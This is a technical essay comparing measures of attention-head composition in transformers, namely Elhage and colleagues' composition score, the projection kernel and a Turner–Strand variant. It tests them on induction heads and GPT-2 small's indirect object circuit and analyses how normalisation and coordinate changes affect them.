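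Unrelated matrices still score above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. They didn't specify how they drew the random matrices, but the choice makes little difference to the average. If the directions of one matrix are random relative to those of the other, the expected value of CS² is exactly $1/d$, however strongly either matrix scales each direction. The models in the paper typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer, so $d = 768$ and the baseline is about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$.

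In the original diagram, only K-composition was clearly above the baseline, and it always involved the same first-layer head, which connected to the induction heads in the second layer. This first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back. Most other heads appeared to take no part in composition.

A large CS shows that the product of two matrices is large, but not what the product does. Reversing the sign of $W_{OV}$ would make the induction head avoid the matching token but leave CS and PK unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked at the eigenvalues of the product, extended to run from tokens to tokens. Positive eigenvalues indicate that tokens tend to match themselves. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, both in this extended product and in the OV matrices that do the copying. Elhage and colleagues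 had picked out these heads for their high K-composition, which raises a worry about circularity. The eigenvalues partly answer it, because a product's being large gives no particular reason to expect its eigenvalues to be positive.

They also used ablation to check that V-composition was unimportant:

1. Run the model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed, and keep all head outputs out of the stream. Save the outputs, which now depend on the token embeddings alone.
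3. Run it a third time, adding the saved outputs to the stream in place of the new ones, and save the new ones for the next run.

Each further run includes paths through one more head, so the change in loss (the model's prediction error) measures the contribution of paths of that length. Paths through two heads contributed little. However, the procedure holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can't detect Q- or K-composition. The evidence for the K-composition link came from weights and attention patterns. In a later comment on the paper, co-author Chris Olah notes that Chan and colleagues have since characterised induction heads more rigorously using causal scrubbing, an intervention method.

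### A bug that made the diagram too clean

Olah also published a correction. The team had written a library to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices, and it contained an error. The trace of a product stays the same when one moves a factor from the end to the front, and so do the nonzero eigenvalues. The library applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it doesn't hold. For example,

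$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the order of two factors can decide whether the norm is 0 or 1.

The norm for K-composition should have been $\|W_Q'^{\top} W'_K W_O W_V\|_F$, but the library computed $\|W'_K W_O W_V W_Q'^{\top}\|_F$ or another rotation of the same four factors. The mistaken product joins the two heads in two places. The term $W'_K W_O$ is large when the later head's keys read the directions that the earlier head writes to, and $W_V W_Q'^{\top}$ is large when the later head's queries and the earlier head's values read the same directions. Induction needs both, because it compares the current token with a token that the previous-token head has copied. The faulty score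 was therefore high for induction and low for other kinds of composition.

The corrected diagram still shows the link from the previous-token head, but it shows more composition overall. Two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits what Elhage and colleagues had seen in other two-layer models, where induction heads match on more than one preceding token, so the cleaner diagram had probably left out real connections.

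### CS and PK as sums of squared cosines

CS and the projection kernel look like different kinds of measure, but an SVD shows that they add up the same squared cosines. Write the earlier head's matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ and the later head's as $W' = U'\Sigma' V'^\top$. For K-composition these are $W_{OV}$ and $W'_{QK}$. The columns $u_j$ of $U$ are the singular directions along which the earlier head writes, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ gives its strength along each one. The columns $v'_i$ of $V'$ are the directions the later head reads, with strengths $\sigma'_i$. The product is

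$$W'W = U'\,\big(\Sigma'\, V'^\top U\, \Sigma\big)\, V^\top .$$

The outer matrices have orthonormal columns, so they don't affect the Frobenius norm. The entry of the middle matrix in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\sigma'_i\,\sigma_j\cos\varphi_{ij}$, where $\varphi_{ij}$ is the angle between $v'_i$ and $u_j$. Squaring the entries, adding them up and dividing by the squared norms gives the expansion in Yamagiwa and colleagues:

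$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p'_i\, p_j \cos^2\varphi_{ij}, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \quad p'_i = \frac{\sigma_i'^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k'^2}.$$

The weights $p_j$ sum to one, as do the $p'_i$, so CS² is a weighted average of squared cosines. PK is the same sum without weights:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos^2\varphi_{ij}.$$

There are 4,096 angles $\varphi_{ij}$, and they differ from the 64 principal angles. The sum is still PK because $U$ and $V'$ are orthonormal bases of the write and read subspaces.

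If all the singular values of each matrix are equal, every weight is $1/m$ and CS² is $\mathrm{PK}/m^2$. Projection matrices are the simplest example. Let $P$ project onto the write subspace and $P'$ onto the read subspace. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so $P^2 = P$, and therefore

$$\|P\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(P) = m, \qquad \|P'P\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(PP'P'P) = \mathrm{tr}(PP') = \mathrm{PK}.$$

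The norm of $P'$ is the same as that of $P$. Putting these values into the definition of CS gives $\mathrm{CS}(P',P)^2 = \mathrm{PK}/m^2$, or

$$\mathrm{PK} = \big(m\,\mathrm{CS}(P',P)\big)^2 .$$

PK is thus the composition score of two heads, ignoring how strongly each head scales its directions. The random baselines also match, since an expected CS² of $1/d$ corresponds to an expected PK of $m^2/d$.

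The weights can change the result a lot. If one direction accounts for 90% of the squared strength on each side, the angle between those two directions has a weight of 0.81 in CS² but is only one of 4,096 terms in PK. CS can therefore be high because a single pair of strong directions is well aligned, while a high PK requires overlap across many directions.

Uneven weights also make CS more variable for unrelated heads. The squared cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean. Averaging 4,096 such terms equally reduces this ratio to roughly 2%. If ten terms have nearly all the weight, the ratio is about 45%, so some unrelated pairs will score well above the baseline by chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that a few dozen terms often dominate the highest scores in GPT-2 small.

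The weights are useful because they hold the information about strength that PK discards. But CS, like PK, does not account for how real inputs are distributed. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the average squared length of its output when the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. CS therefore describes what would pass between two heads if residual vectors had no preferred directions, but Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that they do.

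Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that CS changes if one inserts an invertible $d \times d$ matrix and its inverse between the two heads' matrices. But this insertion amounts to stretching the residual stream, which also changes the angles between subspaces, so the objection is not a reason to prefer PK.

### An attempt to start from axioms

A post on the forum LessWrong, *formalizing composition*, asked what a composition score ought to measure before choosing a formula. Its proposal uses two sets of vectors. The image of the earlier matrix $W$ contains everything it can write, and the kernel of the later matrix $W'$ contains everything that $W'$ maps to zero. The post sets out three axioms:

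- The score is 1 exactly when the image and the kernel share only the zero vector, so nothing the earlier head writes is lost completely.
- The score is 0 exactly when the whole image lies in the kernel.
- In between, the score rises smoothly as the overlap grows.

One formula that satisfies the first two axioms is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\dim(\mathrm{im}\,W \cap \ker W')}{\dim(\mathrm{im}\,W)}.$$

If a head writes in 64 dimensions and the later head ignores 48 of them entirely, $C$ is 0.25.

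However, this formula is useless for trained matrices, because it gives nearly every pair of heads a score of 1, even pairs with random weights. Training produces matrices of full rank, and their directions almost never line up exactly. In a stream of 768 dimensions, the image has 64 dimensions and the kernel has 704. These add up to 768, so the two subspaces generally share only the zero vector, and $C$ is 1. The first axiom causes this problem, because it requires a score of 1 even when almost all of the signal is lost.

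$C$ is the proportion of principal angles that are not exactly 90°, so an angle of 89.9° counts as full communication. PK/64 avoids this by scoring each angle with its squared cosine instead of a 0 or a 1, which also meets the smoothness requirement.

The post itself used the SVD to arrive at a different ideal. On this view, two heads compose most strongly when the later head reads the same directions the earlier head writes, and both heads rank those directions in the same order of strength. Composition is weak if the later head shrinks the directions the earlier head amplifies. PK does not take this ranking into account.

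The CS of Elhage and colleagues is sensitive to the ranking but has an awkward scale. It can reach 1 only if each matrix has a single direction with a nonzero singular value. Two heads with identical 64-dimensional subspaces and equal singular values would score only 0.125. Nick Turner and Jack Strand, whose work the post reports, therefore proposed a smaller denominator:

$$C_{\mathrm{TS}} = \frac{\|W'W\|_F}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i'^2\,\sigma_i^2}},$$

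with both lists of singular values in descending order. The denominator is the largest norm that the product could have, given the two sets of singular values. The product reaches it when the singular directions match in order, so the score is 1 in the case that the post treats as ideal. Applied to projection matrices, the formula gives $\sqrt{\mathrm{PK}/m}$.

The table compares the three measures for 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream. Its last two columns assume equal singular values.

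| Measure | What it does with singular values | Maximum | Identical subspaces | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS | Weights each squared cosine by them | 1 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| Turner–Strand | Uses the same weights, with a smaller denominator | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| PK | Ignores them | 64 | 64 | 5.33 |

The new denominator makes scores easier to compare between heads whose singular values are spread differently. It doesn't change which directions dominate the numerator, so a few strong ones can still determine the result.

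### Repeating the experiment with PK

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the experiment with both measures on attn-only-2l, a public model with two layers of eight heads. Like the original model, it has no MLPs, but it does include layer normalisation. For each measure, they subtracted the average score of 64 pairs of random matrices, set negative results to zero and divided by the largest value. Their diagrams therefore show the strength of each connection relative to the strongest one.

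Yamagiwa and colleagues highlighted the two heads that behaved most like previous-token heads and the two that behaved most like induction heads. For the OK pairing, PK was large between the top induction head and each of the two previous-token heads, and small for all other pairs. CS was large for only one of these two pairs and relatively high for many of the other pairs. They conclude that PK captures the relationship more clearly.

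PK recovers the expected link and shows fewer other links than CS. It is unclear whether the extra links in the CS diagram are noise. The model has 64 pairs of heads in different layers, and the comparison treats two of them as the right answer because of the heads' attention patterns. Nobody intervened on the other 62 to test whether they interact. The original diagram shows that a sparse result can be misleading, since its faulty score also produced one clear link and little else, and the correction restored connections that the error had hidden.

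The second induction head is also a puzzle, because PK links it to neither previous-token head. It may be only weakly an induction head, or it may work in another way. Elhage and colleagues mention a second induction algorithm that uses arithmetic on positions, available to models that store positions in the residual stream. The link might also run through a few strong directions, which PK would dilute.

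### What one known circuit can establish

A two-layer model without MLPs is a favourable place to test these measures, because the product of two heads' matrices covers the whole linear route between them and a computer can list every pair. Both CS and PK find the main previous-token link in this model. A measure that missed it here would be unlikely to work in a deeper model.

This example provides much less evidence about false alarms, because estimating how often a measure flags unconnected heads requires pairs known not to interact. It also concerns only K-composition, since the prominent link runs from an output matrix to a key matrix. Success here therefore doesn't show that the OQ and OV pairings are equally informative.

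Comparing diagrams can't resolve the disagreement over the other previous-token head. PK shows that its write subspace overlaps the subspace the induction head reads for keys. The low CS suggests that the overlap lies in directions that at least one of the two heads scales weakly. Both can be true, in which case PK would correctly show the capacity to interact, while CS might be closer to the size of the effect. Path patching from that head to the induction head's keys, on repeated text, would test this directly.

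## Constructed pairs of heads in which overlap and interaction come apart

When PK and CS disagree about two heads in a trained model, it is hard to tell which is the better guide, because nobody knows in advance whether the heads interact. The heads below are built by hand and use only one or two directions each, so we can work out on paper whether they interact. The same arguments apply to heads with 64 directions.

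### What orthogonality rules out

In K-composition, each entry of $W'_K W_O$ is the dot product of a row of $W'_K$ with a column of $W_O$. If the earlier head's write subspace is orthogonal to the later head's read subspace for keys, all these dot products are zero, and so is the full product:

$$W'_{QK}\,W_{OV} = W_Q'^{\top}\,(W'_K W_O)\,W_V = 0 .$$

The same argument works for queries and values, so some overlap is necessary for direct composition.

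Overlap between two heads' subspaces doesn't guarantee that the heads interact. If the product of the earlier head's output matrix and the later head's input matrix is nonzero, some vector could pass from one head to the other. But the text may never produce that vector, or the later head may receive it without behaving differently.

With normalisation, one head can affect another even when their subspaces don't overlap, so overlap isn't strictly necessary for interaction. RMSNorm, the simplest common form, divides each residual vector by its length (up to a constant) before a head reads it. If the earlier head adds a vector $o$ to the residual vector $x$, at right angles to everything the later head reads, the later head's query changes from $W'_Q x/|x|$ to $W'_Q x/|x+o|$, which has the same direction but a different length. When $x$ and $o$ are perpendicular and equally long, the query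 and all its scores shrink to 71% of their former size. If a token's score was 4 points above the runner-up's, its lead falls to 2.8 points, and its attention weight falls from 55 times the runner-up's to 17 times.

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, prove that a model can avoid this interference only if the subspaces are orthogonal to one another and the part of the residual vector in each subspace always has the same length. To see how much the interference might matter, they trained transformers to add numbers and then changed the lengths of the vectors by up to 10%. In about 1% of cases, attention that had been concentrated on one token moved to another.

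Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured a similar effect at the last normalisation, just before the model makes its prediction. In Pythia-160M, only this normalisation comes after a head in the final layer. They replaced such a head's output with its output on unrelated text. The residual vector usually became shorter, so dividing by its length amplified what the other components had written. For one head, this happened on 91% of the tokens whose prediction it had contributed to most. If the length falls by about 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, which partly hides the loss of the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of the compensation when they disable a head.

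Orthogonal heads can affect each other through normalisation, but only by a single scaling factor at each position. This factor can sharpen or flatten the later head's attention, but it can't convey which name or token the earlier head attended to.

### How far overlap determines the size of the product

Trained heads are never exactly orthogonal, so it matters how much a given amount of overlap says about the product of the two matrices. With the singular directions and strengths from the expansion of CS, the squared norm of the product is

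$$\|W'W\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\sigma_i'^2\,\sigma_j^2\cos^2\varphi_{ij}.$$

PK is the sum of the squared cosines alone. Replacing every strength with the smallest one in its matrix can only lower the total, and replacing it with the largest can only raise it. This gives a bound on both sides:

$$\sigma_{\min}'^2\,\sigma_{\min}^2\,\mathrm{PK}\;\le\;\|W'W\|_F^2\;\le\;\sigma_{\max}'^2\,\sigma_{\max}^2\,\mathrm{PK}.$$

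Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the head's smallest nonzero singular value. If the nonzero singular values of each matrix are all equal, the two bounds are equal and PK determines the norm exactly. If the largest is ten times the smallest in both matrices, the upper bound is 10,000 times the lower bound.

In the simplest example, the earlier head writes along directions $a$ and $b$, and the later head reads along $a$ and $c$, where all three directions are mutually perpendicular. The heads share one direction, so PK is 1. Each head has singular values of 10 and 0.1, and how strongly the heads interact depends on which value each has along the shared direction.

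| Strength of the shared direction in the earlier head | Strength in the later head | PK | Norm of the product | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The top and bottom rows reach the two ends of the bound, so PK and the extreme singular values alone cannot give a tighter bound. A signal spread evenly over the earlier head's inputs would arrive 10,000 times stronger in the top row than in the bottom one, a difference that CS reflects but PK does not.

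The singular values of GPT-2 small's heads are less extreme on the whole. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the effective rank of each weight matrix, a measure of how evenly its strength is spread. They divide the singular values by their sum to get shares $q_i$ and take

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big).$$

The result is 64 if all the singular values are equal and approaches 1 if one dominates. The averages were fairly close to 64 for all four types of matrix, though some heads had noticeably lower values, especially for their output matrices.

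The bound can be loose even when the effective rank is high. If 63 singular values equal 1 and the last equals 0.01, the effective rank is still about 63, but that one direction reduces the lower end of the bound by a factor of 10,000. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a few singular values close to zero, so the lower end is nearly useless for the heads with those values.

The upper end is more useful, but a low PK still doesn't justify dismissing a pair. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small shared their strongest direction and were orthogonal in the other 63. Their PK would be 1, about 40 standard deviations below the random baseline and near the bottom of any ranking, yet the pair could still carry a strong signal along the shared direction. Without knowing the singular values, we can rule out direct composition only if PK is zero.

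### Overlap that real text never uses

CS was the better guide in the table because it includes the strengths of the directions. It has no information about the inputs, however. Let an earlier head read two perpendicular directions, $p$ and $q$, through its values. It writes along $u$ in response to $p$ and along $v$ in response to $q$:

$$W_{OV} = u\,p^\top + v\,q^\top .$$

The later head reads its keys along $v$ and along an unrelated direction $w$, with equal strength. The two heads share $v$, so PK is 1. CS is 0.5, but would be 0.71 if the later head read exactly the two directions that the earlier head writes.

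Now suppose that on real text, the activations at the positions the earlier head attends to have no component along $q$. The head then writes only along $u$, which the later head never reads, so disabling the earlier head would not change the later head's keys. If the component along $q$ were instead a hundred times as large as the component along $p$, nearly everything the earlier head wrote would reach the later head. The weights are identical in both situations, so a measure must also weight the directions by how much of the model's activations lie along them to distinguish the two.

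Something like this probably happens in trained models, though it is hard to say how often. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) applied an SVD to activations on real text and found that the singular values fell off faster for attention outputs than for any other type of activation it examined, so the outputs were concentrated in relatively few directions. Much of this concentration came from the output matrices, which further compressed the heads' combined results. These measurements suggest that many writable directions are little used, but they cover all the heads of a layer together, so they don't identify which of a particular head's 64 directions those are.

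### Overlap that the softmax cancels

A signal can also reach the later head's keys in full strength without changing where the head attends. Suppose an earlier head writes the same vector $c$ at every position. The later head's key at position $j$ becomes $W'_K(x_j + c)$, and its score from position $i$ becomes

$$x_i^\top W'_{QK}\,x_j + x_i^\top W'_{QK}\,c .$$

The added term doesn't contain $j$, so every position gains the same amount. Call that amount $b$. The softmax then gives

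$$\frac{e^{s_j+b}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+b}} = \frac{e^b\,e^{s_j}}{e^b\sum_k e^{s_k}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 produce attention weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the earlier head adds 5 to each score, the weights stay the same. PK and CS for the OK pairing may both be high in this case, even though the later head's attention doesn't depend on the earlier head.

*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) uses the same argument to show that the key bias, a constant vector that many models add to their keys, is redundant. The query bias does affect attention. The value bias is added unchanged to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one.

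An earlier head can easily end up writing the same output at every position. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the start token when they have nothing to match. A head that does so from every position always copies the same source vector. However large the resulting output is, a later head can't use it in its keys to tell positions apart.

Attention depends on how the earlier head's contribution to the later head's keys differs from one key position to another. Running the model and recording only the size of that contribution wouldn't reveal the problem, since the size may be large on every sentence.

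The same constant can have an effect through the other two routes. Adding it to the queries changes each score by $c^\top W'_{QK}\,x_j$, which depends on $j$. Adding it to the values shifts the later head's output by $W'_{OV}\,c$. Q-composition can also cancel, because if the earlier head adds something to the query that matches a feature all the keys contain equally, every score rises by the same amount. In a model with normalisation, the cancellation is only approximate, because the model divides the residual vector at each position by a different length.

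### Interaction without overlap

An MLP between two heads can connect them even if their subspaces are orthogonal. Let the earlier head write only along $a$ and the later head read only along $b$, with $a$ and $b$ perpendicular. PK, CS and the product of the matrices are all zero. Between the heads, put an MLP with a single neuron that reads the amount $x_a$ along $a$ and adds

$$\max(0,\;x_a - 1)$$

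along $b$. When the earlier head writes 3 along $a$, the neuron writes 2 along $b$, and the later head's keys change. When the earlier head writes 0.5, nothing happens.

In GPT-2 small, each layer's MLP comes after its attention heads, so any two heads in different layers have at least one MLP of 3,072 neurons between them. While a neuron like this one is active, its effect is linear, and one could follow the signal by multiplying the neuron's weights between $W'_K$ and $W_O$. But the set of active neurons depends on the text, so there is no single matrix to compare. In Pythia models, a layer's heads and MLP work in parallel, so heads in neighbouring layers have no MLP between them. Those pairs would allow a cleaner test of a measure of direct composition.

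MLP neurons can also partly erase a signal. Rushing and Nanda describe neurons that write the opposite of what an earlier component wrote. On any one prompt, a few neurons did most of the erasing, and they differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda measured effects on the model's prediction, but if such neurons lay between two heads with a large overlap, the later head would receive little of what the earlier one wrote.

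Path patching leaves routes through MLPs open, so it would count the orthogonal pair above as interacting. If it finds an effect between heads with low PK, the low PK may still correctly indicate little direct interaction. Repeating the experiment with the MLPs also held fixed would show whether the effect passes through them or directly between the heads.

### Stretching the residual stream

The angles between two heads' subspaces depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, and some changes of coordinates alter these angles without altering what passes between the heads.

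Let an earlier head write along $(1,0)$ and a later head read along the direction at 45°, which is $(0.71, 0.71)$. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.71. The later head receives the dot product of the two vectors, which is also 0.71. Now stretch the first axis of the stream by a factor of 3, so that everything written along it becomes three times as long, and divide the first coordinate of every reading weight by 3 to compensate. The write vector becomes $(3,0)$ and the read vector becomes $(0.24, 0.71)$. Their dot product is

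$$3\times 0.24 + 0\times 0.71 = 0.71,$$

so the later head receives exactly what it received before. The angle has changed, though. The cosine is now 0.32, which corresponds to about 72°, and PK has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. With one direction per head, CS equals the cosine, so it has fallen as well.

Shrinking the axis to a third instead would raise the cosine to 0.95, and the right factor can give any value strictly between 0 and 1. Rescaling can even separate identical directions. If both heads use the 45° direction, stretching the axis by a factor of 3 lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.6.

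Orthogonality is the exception, because the compensation leaves all dot products between written and reading vectors unchanged, so a dot product of zero stays zero. The argument that overlap is necessary for direct composition therefore holds in any coordinates. The number of principal angles that are exactly 90° also stays the same, since the rank of $W'_K W_O$ determines it. Rewriting the weights in this way therefore does not affect the formula $C$ from the LessWrong post, but a graded measure such as PK needs a fixed notion of length and angle in the residual stream.

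Yao and colleagues explain why writing to the stream and reading from it behave differently. When the coordinates change by a matrix $A$, vectors that a model adds to the stream change by $A$, but weights that read from it change by the inverse transpose of $A$. Their examples are steering vectors, which researchers add to activations, and linear probes, which read a property from activations. They prove that no nonzero rule for converting one kind of vector into the other works in all coordinates, unless one first chooses how to measure angles.

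They also note that any invertible change of basis preserves the dimension of the intersection of two subspaces, though it can alter the principal angles between them. This is true for same-type pairings, where both subspaces change in the same way, but not for OQ, OK and OV, as the example of two identical directions showed.

### What normalisation allows

The exact value of PK between a write and a read subspace would mean little if every such stretch were possible in a real model, but normalisation prevents most of them. The residual vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both have length 1, and the later head in the example reads 0.71 from each. The stretch changes the vectors to $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and lowers the head's reading weight for the first axis to 0.24. RMSNorm then divides each vector by its length, which returns the first to $(1,0)$. The head now reads 0.24 from the first vector and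 still reads 0.71 from the second, so the rewritten model no longer computes the same thing as the original.

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes more generally that standard layer normalisation is incompatible with arbitrary invertible changes of coordinates. But rotations preserve lengths, and Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that rotating the stream and the weights to match therefore leaves the outputs of a model with RMSNorm unchanged. They used this to compress models by rotating the stream so that its least important directions lay along separate coordinates, then deleting those coordinates.

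Two further features of real models limit which rotations leave their outputs unchanged. First, LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling them. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from every other. Second, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, the gain, after normalising. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if the gains stay separate from the weights, a model with RMSNorm allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. A model with LayerNorm allows only reordering them and flipping all the signs together. These changes altered the outputs of seven models by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error, whereas flipping individual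 signs in GPT-2 changed its logits by about 106.

Ashkboos and colleagues remove both complications before rotating anything, by multiplying the gains into the matrices that read the normalised vector and subtracting the mean from the matrices that write to the stream. This reduces the normalisation to plain RMSNorm without changing the model's outputs. In this form, the coordinate changes that normalisation permits are rotations and uniform scaling, which are also the ones that leave PK unchanged. Changes inside a head don't affect PK either. PK is therefore well defined for a transformer with normalisation, but in a model without it, the stretch would make PK ambiguous.

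The random baseline is less secure than PK because it changes with the dimension of the stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the rotation to a map that places the stream in a larger space, again without changing the model's outputs. Putting GPT-2 small's stream in 1,536 dimensions this way leaves every PK the same but lowers the baseline $m^2/d$ from 5.33 to 2.67. A pair that was exactly at the baseline would then be nearly 50 standard deviations above it. The baseline assumes that heads could use all the stream's dimensions equally, which is an assumption about the space rather than about the two heads.

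### Folding normalisation into GPT-2 small's weights

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how much these choices matter in practice. LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{std}(x)}+\beta ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the gain, $\beta$ is a learned offset and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. They prepared the weights in two steps, neither of which changes the model's outputs:

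1. Multiply each column of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ by the gain for that coordinate, and centre the rows so that they ignore the mean. The offset $\beta$ goes into the bias terms.
2. Subtract from each column of $W_O$ its own mean, since the next normalisation would remove it anyway.

This differs from the compensated stretch because the gain changes the effective reading weights and nothing on the writing side cancels it. The gain scales the normalised vector before $W_K$ is applied, so the original $W_K$ alone does not determine what the head reads. If the gains for two coordinates were 3 and 1, a head whose raw weights read at 45° would effectively read along $(3,1)$, and its cosine with a write direction of $(1,0)$ would be 0.95 instead of 0.71.

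For each of the OQ, OK and OV pairings, Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs before and after this preparation and counted how many appeared in both lists.

| Pairing | Pairs kept by PK, out of 20 | Pairs kept by CS, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| OQ | 19 | 1 |
| OK | 20 | 4 |
| OV | 18 | 11 |
| Total, out of 60 | 57 | 16 |

They also correlated the scores from before and after the preparation for all 16 ways of pairing two heads' matrices. The correlation averaged 0.989 for PK, but for CS it fell as low as 0.546, between the earlier head's keys and the later head's outputs. Afterward, many pairs of heads appeared in the CS lists for both OQ and OK, and those lists also contained links between distant layers that had previously appeared only for OV.

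The definitions suggest why PK is so much more stable. Suppose the gain is 10 on one coordinate and 1 on all the others. The part of a read subspace that doesn't involve this coordinate has at least 63 dimensions, and the gain doesn't change it. Only one dimension can turn, so PK can change by at most 1. If the coordinate's axis lies inside the read subspace, PK doesn't change at all. But if the head previously read all 64 directions with equal strength, that axis's share of the total squared strength rises from 1.6% to 61%, and CS would then depend mainly on whether the earlier head writes along it.

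Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates in trained models carry more meaning than the architecture's mathematics would suggest. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each coordinate separately. Heads that read or write strongly along a few such coordinates would be especially sensitive to the gains. This can't be the full explanation, because the same gains multiply a layer's queries, keys and values, but the scores changed more for QQ and KK than for VV. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave that difference to future work.

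The experiment shows that PK's ranking hardly depends on which version of the weights a researcher loads, which is a practical advantage. TransformerLens, a widely used library, prepared weights this way by default until version 3, released in April 2026, but no longer does. Two studies of CS in GPT-2 small could therefore have used the same definition and still found mostly different top pairs. The choice of weights can still affect PK's results when a study relies on a cut-off. One of the three pairs that dropped out of its lists consisted of L8H10, an S-inhibition head, and L10H6, one of the heads that take over when the name movers fail.

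However, stability is not evidence of interaction. Ranking pairs by the numbers in the heads' names would give the same list before and after, but we would learn nothing from it about which heads work together. PK would be just as stable for overlaps that the model never uses on real text or that the softmax cancels.

The result also does not show that CS is wrong. The prepared weights include the gains, which affect what a head reads, so some of the change in CS may be a correction. Yamagiwa and colleagues mainly compare PK with CS diagrams that use the original weights, without the gains. A fairer comparison would use prepared weights for both measures. Once the weights include the gains, the only remaining rewritings are rotations, uniform scaling and changes inside a head, none of which affects CS.

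## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and two other models

Hand-built pairs of heads show how overlap can fail to predict interaction, but not how often this happens in a trained model. Measuring that requires a model in which interventions have already shown which heads work together. The best-studied case is GPT-2 small's circuit for the IOI task, which Yamagiwa and colleagues made their main test of PK. They scored all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers for the OQ, OK and OV pairings, using PK, CS and three other measures. Then they checked the results against the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, such as S-inhibition heads and name movers.

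### Agreement overall, disagreement at the top

Over all 9,504 pairs, PK and CS produce similar rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.885 for OQ, 0.844 for OK and 0.866 for OV. This is expected because both measures add up the same squared cosines and differ only in the weights. But when Yamagiwa and colleagues looked only at pairs in the top 3% of at least one measure, the correlations fell to −0.251, −0.109 and 0.186. Many pairs in the top 3% on CS alone had a small PK.

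The top pairs matter most because researchers who want to know which heads interact will take the first few dozen pairs and test them by intervening on the model. Whether a pair ranks 4,000th or 6,000th makes no practical difference, but thousands of such pairs determine the overall correlation. Two measures can therefore have a correlation of 0.88 and still lead researchers to test almost entirely different pairs.

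The selection causes part of the fall. A pair qualifies by scoring high on either measure, so the selection excludes every pair on which the measures agree because both are low. If PK and CS were normally distributed with the same overall correlation, their rank correlation within such a selection would be only about 0.1. The OV figure is therefore unremarkable, but the OK figure is somewhat below what selection alone would produce, and the OQ figure is well below it.

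The singular values probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. In GPT-2 small, some heads have a few very large singular values, mainly in the QK matrices of early layers and the OV matrices of late layers. CS depends heavily on the directions with those large values, so more of its high scores are likely to be accidental. The pairs with the highest CS do often join an early layer to a late one. For example, OV scores from layer 1 to layer 11 are high.

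### The strongest connections in GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues drew a "wiring diagram" for each measure, with heads as points and the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of OQ, OK and OV as edges, for a total of 60 edges. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads with their roles in the IOI task. In the PK diagram, 18 edges connect two labelled heads, compared with only 3 in the CS diagram.

With the labels that Yamagiwa and colleagues used, 578 of the 9,504 pairs (6.1%) consist of two labelled heads. Sixty edges drawn at random would therefore include between three and four such pairs on average. CS finds no more than expected by chance, while PK finds about five times as many.

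The diagrams with 10 and 30 edges per pairing show how quickly PK's advantage fades:

| Rank within each pairing | Number of edges | Both ends labelled, PK | Both ends labelled, CS | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 11–20 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 21–30 | 30 | 4 | 7 | 1.8 |

CS is ahead in the last row. The numbers are small, but PK's lead seems to depend on the first 20 or so pairs.

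Both diagrams use the original weights, but this doesn't seem to put CS at a disadvantage. With the layer normalisation gains folded in, 17 of PK's 60 edges have two labelled ends, and none of CS's do.

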